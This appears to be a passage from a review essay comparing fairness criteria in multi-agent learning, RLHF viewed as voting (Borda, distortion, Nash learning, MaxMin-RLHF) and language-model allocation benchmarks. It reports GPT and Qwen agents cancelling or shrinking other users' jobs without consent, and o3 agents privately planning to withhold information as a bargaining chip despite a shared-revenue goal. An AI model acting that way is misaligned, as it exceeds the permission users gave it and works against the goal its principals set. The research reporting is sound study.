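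Xu and colleagues conclude that proportional fairness sustains cooperation where a utilitarian approach fails. This is true of the two training methods in their experiment, but, as with the language model of Zhu and colleagues, it can't be a criticism of the sum as a standard. One group reached a total of 120, so a group that picks 40 falls far short of the maximum, and a utilitarian would prefer the group trained on the product.

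### Working out who earned the reward

The likely cause is the credit-assignment problem. When seven agents share one reward, an agent that stands still gets as much as the one that picked the apples, so the reward contains little information about what either of them should do. Suppose each agent's harvest varies by about 3 apples from one episode to the next, independently of the others. The total then varies by about 8 apples, so an agent that learns from the total needs roughly seven times as many episodes to detect the effect of a change in its behaviour as one that learns from its own harvest. Meanwhile it may settle into a role, such as idling near the river, and never get a clear signal to change.

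Training on the product reduces the problem by dividing each agent's gains by what that agent expects to get over the episode. An extra apple for an agent that expects 2 counts ten times as much as one for an agent that expects 20. An agent that gets almost nothing therefore learns mostly from its own apples, which is what it needs to start picking. Xu and colleagues give much the same explanation, which implies that the advantage fades as shares become equal, because everyone's apples are then scaled alike and the shared reward is as noisy as before.

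The results for partial altruism fit this. Xu and colleagues also trained groups on the logarithmic mix with other values of $\alpha$. The group with $\alpha = 0.7$ picked the most apples, and the one with $\alpha = 1$ did worst on both apples and equality. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the harvest fell, apparently because the others' payoffs counted too little in each agent's reward for the agents to clean. A second, less stable training algorithm did best at 0.5. So groups did better when the agents' rewards included some selfishness than when they included none.

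Xu and colleagues compared the sum with the product only at $\alpha = 1$, which leaves open how the two compare at other values. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, had already tried the sum with other weights, using seven agents in a version of the same game. Each agent keeps a fixed share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other six. An agent that keeps 25% gives 12.5% to each of the others, so another agent's apple counts half as much as its own, the same mix as $\alpha = 0.5$. The table gives the average total per episode in this game and in a version of Harvest.

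| Share kept | Equivalent $\alpha$ | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.33 | 3,646 | 295 |
| 29% | 0.4 | 4,173 | 540 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4,613 | 510 |
| 22% | 0.6 | 4,289 | 524 |
| 18% | 0.75 | 4,313 | not listed |

The best result in Clean Up came at 25%, but with five training runs, the differences between that row and the two below it could easily be chance. The jump from 33% to 29% in Commons Harvest is much clearer. The earlier *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses algebra to work out how much players can keep in small games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, they could keep two thirds.

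Willis and colleagues found that agents trained on the plain total also learned to cooperate in both games. They started with agents that had already learned to clean and pick on their own, and trained them for 18 million steps at each stage, compared with 300,000 steps in all for Xu and colleagues. The total can apparently work as a training signal in this kind of environment if the agents have the basic skills and enough time.

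Even agents trained to maximise the total may fall well short of the maximum. In Commons Harvest, seven agents trained this way collected less between them than a single agent did alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if one had harvested while the other six stayed in an empty corner. This shortfall is not an objection to utilitarianism either.

Xu and colleagues list several limits of their experiment. They have no proof that their algorithms settle on a stable outcome, and the algorithm behind the main result puts the fairness term into a standard method without the usual guarantee that each update is an improvement. Newer algorithms might achieve a higher total payoff. Apples also grew back fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so the experiment provides little evidence about scarcity, when fair division is hardest.

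### The agent that only cleans

Even if agents learned this game perfectly, maximising the sum of payoffs could still favour different behaviour from maximising their product. In one run that Willis and colleagues recorded, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples. If walking between the river and the orchard wastes time, this division of labour may well give the highest total. But the product is zero because the cleaner gets nothing, so an agent maximising the product would want the cleaners to take turns.

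How badly off the cleaner is depends on whether the agents actually share the apples or only share rewards during training. Suppose the other six agents pick 4,613 apples in equal amounts and everyone keeps 25% of its own reward. If the agents hand over the apples, the cleaner ends up with about 577 and each picker with about 673. If the sharing exists only in the training signal, the cleaner gets a good score but no apples. That is acceptable if only the software is affected, but not if the cleaner works for a person. Willis and colleagues have real transfers in mind when they suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits.

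### An equal share of the decision

All these criteria concern how many apples each agent ends up with. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, look instead at whose preferences determine what the group does. In a multi-agent bandit, a group repeatedly picks one of several options, and each agent gets its own payoff from that option. The group has to learn the payoffs by trying the options, and its policy sets the probability of picking each one.

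A policy is procedurally fair if its probability can be divided into equal shares, one per agent, with each share going entirely to that agent's favourite option or options. For example, suppose two agents get 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, while a third agent gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Each agent controls a third of the probability, so the fair policy picks the first option two thirds of the time.

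A policy's score is the largest part of it that one can attribute to the agents in this way, without exceeding a third for anyone. If the group tosses a fair coin, the first agent can place its whole third on the first option, which leaves only a sixth for the second agent. The third agent can place its whole third on the second option. The score is $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{5}{6}$. The main criteria compare as follows:

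| The group maximises | Chance of the first option | Expected payoffs | Total | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Product, or equal say | 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/3 | 1 |
| Lowest payoff, or equality | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 5/6 |

Procedural fairness, which gives each agent an equal say, leads to the same result as maximising the product here, but the two differ when a good compromise is available. If we add an option that gives all three agents 0.9, maximising the sum, the product or the minimum payoff means choosing it every time. Under procedural fairness, the agents never choose it because it is nobody's favourite, so they all have a lower expected payoff.

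Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value a say in the decision for its own sake. They imagine two children choosing car seats. One always gets the second-best seat, while the other alternates between the best and the worst. Their payoffs may balance, but only the second child ever gets the best seat. This is a fair objection to the seating arrangement, but a much weaker reason to reject a compromise that all three agents would vote for. A child with an equal say should be able to use it to ask for a compromise. Caiata and colleagues do report that procedurally fair policies lost little by the usual measures of outcomes in their experiments, while maximising outcomes gave some agents much less of a say. They also prove that a fair policy gives each of $n$ agents at least $1/n$ of the most it could expect.

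Suppose the options are which one of seven agents cleans the river, and each agent only wants somebody else to do it. Under this rule, six agents could place their entire shares on the seventh, who would clean six days out of seven, and the policy would still count as procedurally fair. The method that Caiata and colleagues use avoids this by maximising the product of the agents' chances of getting a favourite option, which makes each agent clean one day in seven.

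### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Language models don't need millions of steps to learn that a polluted river reduces the apple harvest, and a designer can give them written rules. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for rules that maximise a group score, calculated as 0.5 times output plus 0.3 times survival minus 0.2 times conflict. The best rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. These rules gave very concrete guidance, such as depositing resources at once, and the agents following them hardly communicated.

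The survival term was meant to reflect Rawls's concern for the worst off. But the simulation removed four of the six agents whatever they did, so survival was 33% under every set of rules except one that included an instruction to attack other agents. In practice, the search for better rules therefore optimised almost entirely for output.

Agents with good preferences can still fail to share a resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine language-model agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With one of the models, Sol, groups completed 6.0 jobs on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent also saw a different number, but only 5.1 when all nine saw the same number. The agents requested the main option about equally often with shared and with different numbers (160 and 158 times out of 216), but the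 requests were distributed differently within each group. Nine identical agents with the same information tend to make the same choice, and valuing the group's welfare, however highly, does not determine which of them should choose differently.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the most realistic comparison. It tested language-model agents on 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete over a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a joint order or booking. In one condition, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other but were given no common goal. The figures are for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and are percentages of the best achievable result.

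| Setting | Coordinator (Opus, Sonnet) | One agent per user (Opus, Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 |
| Merge queue | 92, 93 | 81, 78 |
| Clinic | 84, 74 | 71, 65 |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. For the computing budget and the merge queue, the standard is close to a sum of payoffs, since it is the total value of the finished work, with important jobs weighted more heavily.

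Much of the separate agents' trouble came from inactivity and failed communication rather than from each agent fighting for its own user. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles the lazy agents in CleanUp, although no shared reward had taught these agents to be idle. In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but the request had reached that agent's context in only 47–67% of cases.

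The coordinator does better partly because it hears from everyone and so has more information. The clinic scenarios are a rough test of this. When each patient's facts came in a single call, three of the five models did nearly as well with separate agents as with a coordinator. When the facts were scattered over several calls, those three did 15 to 36 points worse with separate agents. Opus 5 was an exception, with a gap of 12 to 14 points either way. In most of the cases its teams missed, an agent had all the facts but still failed to book the patient.

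Changing the agents' procedures worked well. For the computing budget, adding an agent to direct the others and rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams' score from 71% to 95%. The coordinator scored 84%, but didn't have those instructions. Blocking agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 orders, compared with 46% for rerunning them without this change.

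With the computing budget, the GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. An agent that maximised the total value of finished work would have reason to cancel a stranger's less important job, whereas an agent with a duty to leave other people's work alone would let the more important job fail unless the stranger agreed.

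## What training on human judgements maximises

The agents in the last two sections mostly trained on formulas that researchers had picked, such as the sum or the product of payoffs. Developers train most deployed language models on people's comparisons of answers instead. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the foundational technique of AI alignment and says that all the leading labs use it. When people disagree about which answer is better, training resolves the disagreement in some way, so it follows a criterion even if nobody chose one.

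The standard procedure has three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer pools their choices anonymously.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points means 95%.
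3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Step 2 treats disagreement between people as noise. If 70% of people prefer one answer, the reward model represents them as a single person who prefers it 70% of the time.

### A vote by average win rate

In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that, with enough comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule does. This 18th-century voting method ranks each answer by its average win rate, the chance that a random person prefers it to a random rival.

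The proof is short. Fitting raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than the current scores predict, and lowers it if the answer wins less often. It stops when the predicted average win rate of every answer equals the actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

The average covers the same rivals $z$ for every answer, so the right-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores. Ranking by score therefore gives the same order as ranking by win rate. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

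Suppose three people rank answer P first, Q second and R third, while two people rank Q first, R second and P third. P wins 60% of its comparisons with Q and 60% with R. Q wins 40% against P and 100% against R, an average of 70%, so Q gets the highest reward although most people prefer P.

The sum of payoffs could favour either answer. If the three get 10 from P and 9 from Q, and the two get 0 from P and 10 from Q, the totals are 30 for P and 47 for Q. If the payoffs from P stay the same but the three get 1 from Q and the two get 2, the totals are 30 for P and 7 for Q. The rankings are the same in both cases, and the reward model scores the same answer higher.

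The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparisons. Without R, P beats Q by 60% to 40%. Adding R, which everyone ranks below Q, puts Q first. Adding three paraphrases of P then puts P first again, with an average win rate of 54% to Q's 52%, if people choose between the versions at random. Language models often produce paraphrases, so the reward can depend on how many versions of an answer happen to be included. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

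Many developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. The scores then rank answers by how many majority contests each one wins, which is a different voting method called the Copeland rule. In the example, P beats both rivals and comes first, so this apparent data cleaning changes the winner.

Actual reward models can do worse than either voting rule because they must also score answers that nobody has compared, so they can't score each answer independently. The survey reports a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a fitted model can rank an answer below one that everyone likes less. Maximising the sum, the product or the lowest payoff would never produce such a ranking.

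The third step then magnifies small differences in score. With a weak penalty for drifting, the language model gives the top-scoring answer almost every time, even if it leads narrowly. (The equivalence between pooled training and following a random labeller, described earlier, holds for a system that picks each answer about as often as the labels imply.)

### When the vote misses the total

Suppose one answer gives three people utilities of (2, 2, 0) and another gives them (1, 1, 9). The first has a total of 4 and the second a total of 11. But if each person votes for the answer that is better for them, the first wins by two votes to one, because each vote counts equally however much the voter stands to gain.

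Noise in people's choices can help here, because people who care less make more mistakes. Suppose a person picks the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(\beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference in utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose. With $\beta = 1$, the first two people pick the first answer 73% of the time and the third almost never does, so the first answer wins only 49% of comparisons and the second gets the higher reward. With $\beta = 2$, the first answer wins 59%. But noise does little to distinguish large stakes from even larger ones. At $\beta = 1$, someone with 3 units at stake already chooses correctly 95% of the time, so tripling the stakes hardly changes the data.

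In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much welfare this can cost. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of what they could have had. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

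$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

even with unlimited people. Without the penalty for drifting, standard training has a distortion of at most the square of this number, and for large $\beta$ at least about $\beta$, twice the minimum.

| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a perfect answer over a worthless one | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
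|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The minimum comes from a case in which all the answers look alike. Let $\beta$ be 5, and suppose that about 20% of people get 1 from a special answer and 0 from the others, while the remaining 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority's stake is ten times as large, but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50–50 (by 49 percentage points instead of 12). The two groups therefore cancel out, and every comparison between two answers splits evenly. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the data don't distinguish them, so with many answers a method will almost certainly miss the special one.

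The penalty for drifting can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, A, B and C, where C is popular but the original model hardly ever gives it. The penalty keeps C rare, so the choice is effectively between A and B. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and nearly everyone gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and 0 from B, while one person in 5,000 gets 1 from B and 0 from the others. If almost all the comparisons involve C, the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. Both nearly always lose, but B loses slightly less often because the few people who prefer it almost always choose it over C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A's average utility is about 500 times as high. In cases like this, distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$.

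*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that the exponential loss is caused by a large mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the original model tends to give. If there is no mismatch and the developer caps extreme rewards, standard training comes within a constant factor of the minimum loss. This paper is a better guide than the earlier one for a developer who collects comparisons of the model's own answers. It suggests that standard training is a tolerable way to approximate total payoff, though not to maximise it.

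All of this assumes that raters report what is good for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that training often conflates judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. Someone who marks an answer as less harmful is applying a standard and may gain nothing from it. Even a method with no distortion would then maximise average approval by that standard, which may differ from the welfare of the model's users.

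### Nash learning is not Nash welfare

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum distortion. It doesn't use the scores and instead treats training as a game between two policies. Each produces an answer, and the one whose answer people prefer wins. The developer looks for an equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

If one answer wins a majority against every other, the equilibrium is to always give that answer. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the equilibrium mixes the three. Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery.

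The guarantee follows almost directly from the fact that the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with every alternative, including the policy with the highest average utility. A policy with very low utility could not do that, given how choices depend on utility. The argument also works when both policies must stay near the original model, so Nash learning keeps the guarantee in the case with C where standard training fails badly.

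Nash learning and Nash welfare, the product of payoffs, are both named after John Nash but are otherwise unrelated. Suppose two answers give three people utilities of (2, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 9), and people choose without error. Nash learning always gives the first answer, because two of the three people prefer it. Nash welfare favours the second, because its product is 9 and the first answer's is 0. Nash learning's better worst-case guarantee applies to the sum of utilities, and it gives no special weight to the worst off.

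### What one comparison per person leaves out

Some criteria need information that no method can extract from single comparisons. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal and a vote between the two would split evenly, but maximin, equality and the product all favour the first answer.

Now suppose the answers are swapped, so that the second is worth 2 to everyone. People still split evenly, but the egalitarian criteria now favour the second. If each person makes one comparison, the two populations produce identical data, however many people are asked.

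Asking each person about two different pairs of answers can show which tastes go together in one person, whereas asking the same question twice doesn't help. Suppose half of one population likes formal answers, half dislikes them, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, half like long answers, half dislike them, and nobody cares about formality. Everyone sees two pairs, each with a formal and an informal answer. The formal answer is slightly longer in the first pair and slightly shorter in the second. Each pair splits the vote evenly in both populations, but everyone in the first population picks the formal answer either twice or never, while everyone in the second picks it exactly once. A developer who keeps each person's two choices together can therefore tell that a very formal answer would divide the first population but not the second.

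In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general version. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that each person's weight vector has length 1, and that researchers can find pairs of answers that differ in any direction. One comparison per person is then enough to identify the average weights, which are all a developer needs to maximise the sum of utilities. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, so a developer could in principle optimise for the spread of utilities or for their product. One comparison is enough to identify this distribution if people also say whether their preference is strong and researchers can control how much the answers differ.

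The success with the sum is compatible with the minimum distortion above because the two results rest on different assumptions, particularly about length. Under the length assumption, someone who cares a great deal about formality must care less about everything else, so nobody can have more at stake overall than anyone else. This settles by stipulation how to compare different people's payoffs.

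In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) reach a similar conclusion without fixing the length. In their model, one two-way choice per person cannot reveal the distribution of tastes, however many people take part, but one choice among three answers per person can, under mild conditions. Adding a third answer would be easy. Still, these results describe what unlimited data could reveal, and learning the whole distribution takes many more people than learning the average. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the question of how much observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and how much comes from forcing a two-way choice on people who have no clear preference.

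### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to replace the implicit vote with an egalitarian criterion. It needs several comparisons from each user and a record of who made them. The method sorts users into a fixed number of groups and fits a reward model to each group. It then moves each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's choices, refits the models, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Then each round of training finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

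In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. Standard training neglected the minority here, but the two groups' preferences didn't really conflict, since a review can easily be both.

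A larger experiment used the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of user groups, with GPT-4 playing the users. In one pair, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were the same size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large. The next table shows the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against the original model, as judged by GPT-4 using the standards of the first and second group in each pair.

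| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| One reward model, ratio of ten to one | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

The gain over the last row is large for every minority, but the middle row is the fairer comparison because Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have learned their own groups from evenly mixed users. The gain over the middle row is 8 points for one group and 3 or less for the other five. With only 50 test prompts, each prompt accounts for about 2 points. Much of the minorities' disadvantage in the last row could therefore come from unbalanced data, which a developer could also correct by giving the minorities' comparisons more weight.

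A deeper problem with comparing the groups' rewards is that human comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it can change which group has the lowest reward and therefore which group the training helps.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by minimising the largest *regret*, the gap between what a group gets and what it would get from a model trained for it alone. Suppose one group has a reward of 3 and could have 10, while another has 2 and can't have more. Maximin concentrates on the second group, which it can't help. The regrets are 7 and 0, so their method helps the first group. Adding a constant to a group's scores doesn't affect its regret, but multiplying them by one does, so the groups still need a common unit. Their method also allows for uncertainty about which group a user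 belongs to.

Another way to help minorities is to give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that uses a user's group memberships to achieve the minimum distortion for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. Nash learning produced higher average welfare than random serving but left several groups worse off.

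The simulated tasters made no errors in this test, so the theoretical limit on distortion was infinite, but the actual losses were modest. This was partly because every method had to stay fairly close to serving the coffees at random. The results still suggest that typical losses are much smaller than the worst cases.

Personalised answers remove much of the conflict between groups, because a coffee recommendation for one person doesn't have to suit anyone else. They can't remove it when an agent divides a single budget or makes one booking for a whole group, because the same decision affects every user.

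## What language models do when they divide resources or serve a group

Researchers have also tested how language models with no training on a moral reward divide resources and work in groups. Any criterion these models follow comes from their general training and the wording of the task.

### A mayor with twelve workers

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models play the mayor of a small town who assigns tasks to twelve members. The members were weaker language models, and the tasks were maths problems and questions that require combining several facts. A member earned a commission for every task it received, solved or not, and the mayor could pass an unsolved task to someone else. Each of the 63 task sequences contained 50 tasks that the same members tended to solve, so favouring the strong members was always more efficient than sharing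 the work out.

The prompt asked the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", without saying how to weigh one against the other. After each assignment, the mayor saw the members' records and the group's current efficiency and Gini coefficient. Efficiency is the number of solved tasks divided by the computing cost. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the members' task counts. If $k$ of the twelve members share all the work equally, fairness is $k/12$, so three members would give a score of 0.25. The overall score is fairness times efficiency.

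The table compares some of the models with three simple rules. (The overall scores differ a little from the product of the two columns, presumably because of averaging over sequences.)

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: member with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: a member with one of the best efficiency records | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
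| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.45 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Rule: random member | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian and accept severe inequality for productivity. The inequality is real, but the productivity is unimpressive, so the results look more like poor allocation than a preference for the largest total. The most efficient model reached 69, while a rule that picked from the members with the best records reached 122, so a mayor who cared only about output could have done far better. GPT-5 concentrated the work about as much as if five members had shared it all, but was only 31% more efficient than random assignment.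 Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models on the overall score, and no model beat either of the other two rules in the table.

One cause seems to be that the models relied on the members' reputations. At the start, each mayor received a table of the members' scores on standard tests. Grok 4's assignments correlated at 0.88 with those scores and only 0.26 with the members' actual efficiency. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76.

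"Utilitarian" is also a strange word for what the benchmark measures. It treats a member's welfare as the number of tasks they receive, because each one brings a commission. But every assignment pays one commission, so for a given number of assignments the total is the same whoever gets them. A mayor who wanted to maximise total commissions should choose members who are likely to fail, since somebody else is then paid to try the same task. If commissions are worth less to members who already have many, a utilitarian would also spread them out. Efficiency matters to a utilitarian only if somebody benefits from the solved tasks, and the benchmark doesn't include such a person.

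Multiplying fairness by efficiency to get the overall score is also a moral choice, because it lets a doubling of one make up for a halving of the other, and someone could reasonably reject that exchange rate. Hunyuan-TurboS ranks first among the models on efficiency alone, while Grok 4 ranks last on efficiency but second on fairness. Although the score is a product, it has little in common with Nash welfare. If eleven members share the work equally and the twelfth gets none, fairness is still 0.92, but Nash welfare, the product of the twelve task counts, is zero.

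### Shorter reasoning and social pressure

Shi and colleagues also limited nine of the models to a single sentence of reasoning per assignment. Inequality rose in eight of them, which Shi and colleagues interpret as models becoming more utilitarian when they think less. But efficiency rose in only five of the nine, and only slightly in two of those. Hunyuan-TurboS became worse on both measures, with its Gini coefficient rising from 0.55 to 0.74 and its efficiency falling from 69 to 47, a result no utilitarian would choose. A model with so little room to reason probably keeps choosing the same few members, whether or not that is efficient.

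Social pressure had a more predictable effect. The researchers added one of four passages to the prompt for ten models. Promising rewards for equal distribution and threatening penalties for inequality each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, but rewards lowered efficiency by 7.3 and threats by 6.3. Appeals to social norms and to the intrinsic value of fairness raised fairness by only 0.03 and 0.02, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to threats, gaining 0.23 in fairness and losing 17.9 in efficiency.

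Shi and colleagues present this as a vulnerability, which it would be if a worker could slip such a passage into the prompt. But the original instruction didn't specify how to balance fairness and efficiency, and a penalty for inequality helps to settle that. An allocator that ignored the penalty would be harder to control. Anyone who deploys one of these models with a vague request for fairness and efficiency leaves a large part of the moral decision to the model.

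### Judging one's own share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, report results that seem to contradict the view that models are indifferent to inequality. They put models in the position of a recipient, usually one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people given the same questions.

A division is proportional if each of the four gets at least a quarter of the total value, by their own valuation. It is envy-free if nobody values another person's bundle above their own. In one question, the participant values the whole treasure at \$236 and their own items at \$73. Their share meets the proportional standard because it is worth more than a quarter of the total (\$59). But if another pirate has items that the participant values at \$100, the division isn't envy-free. Since items often can't be divided evenly enough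 to meet these standards, theorists also use weaker ones. One allows envy that would disappear if the other person gave up a single item.

People accepted about half of the shares that met only a weaker standard. Most models accepted far fewer, and the advanced reasoning models accepted almost none, although they nearly always accepted envy-free divisions. One comparison covered shares that were proportional or met one of two weaker standards. When participants could see only their own items, people accepted 80% of these shares and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, accepted 33%. When participants could see everyone's items, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%.

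This strictness is hard to tell apart from self-interest, because participants always judge their own share. Someone who refuses less than a quarter may be defending a principle or holding out for more. The swaps participants chose are better evidence. In one version, participants learned how much the other pirates valued the relevant bundles and could keep their own bundle or swap it. Every model accepted more than 80% of the available swaps that benefited both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. But most models never made a swap that helped the other pirate at their own expense, and a substantial fraction of people did. A swap that costs the participant \$5 and gives the other pirate \$30 more raises the total, so an agent that maximised the sum would accept it.

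The differences between the two studies' tasks help reconcile their results. The mayor is an outsider who gets no commission, while the pirate has a stake in the outcome. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that allocated items gave more weight to total payoff than people did, so the role probably matters. The form of the decision also differs, since the pirate judges a finished division while the mayor chooses who should do the next task, up to about a hundred times. Choosing the strongest candidate is sensible each time, even if the accumulated result is very unequal.

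The same model can also look egalitarian or selfish depending on how a question is worded. Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning of three of the models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, with everyone's valuations available, the three relied mostly on envy-freeness (56–95% of cases). When asked whether they wanted to swap, they reasoned mainly about their own payoff in 65–97% of cases, unless the division was already envy-free. If asked as a member who got three tasks, a model may well call the division it made as mayor unfair. This could be tested directly by showing it the task counts from that run and asking whether the division was fair.

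### Told to maximise the total

The instructions in those two studies did not name the sum as the goal. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told agents to maximise the group's total revenue and made doing so as easy as possible. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, which other agents usually held. A public directory listed who had what. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy, but only the agent that completed the task earned the revenue.

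Sending a piece on request is therefore a Pareto improvement. The sum, the product and leximin all favour it, and a selfish agent has no direct reason to refuse. A simple program that requested everything, sent everything and submitted at once completed 204 tasks. The next table gives each model's result as a percentage of that total. The last two columns show the results when the researchers automated one side of the exchange, so that the agents controlled only the sending or only the requesting and submitting.

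| Model | Normal play | Agents control only sending | Agents control only requesting and submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 was able to do the work, since it reached 95% when the program answered its requests, but its agents shared information poorly. About 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one such note, an o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

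Yadav and colleagues make the same diagnosis for o3-mini, but the evidence is weaker. In normal play, the o3-mini agents answered about 95% of the requests they received. Their result fell from 50% to 17% only when the program requested every missing piece from every holder in every round. The agents may simply have failed to keep up with the number of requests.

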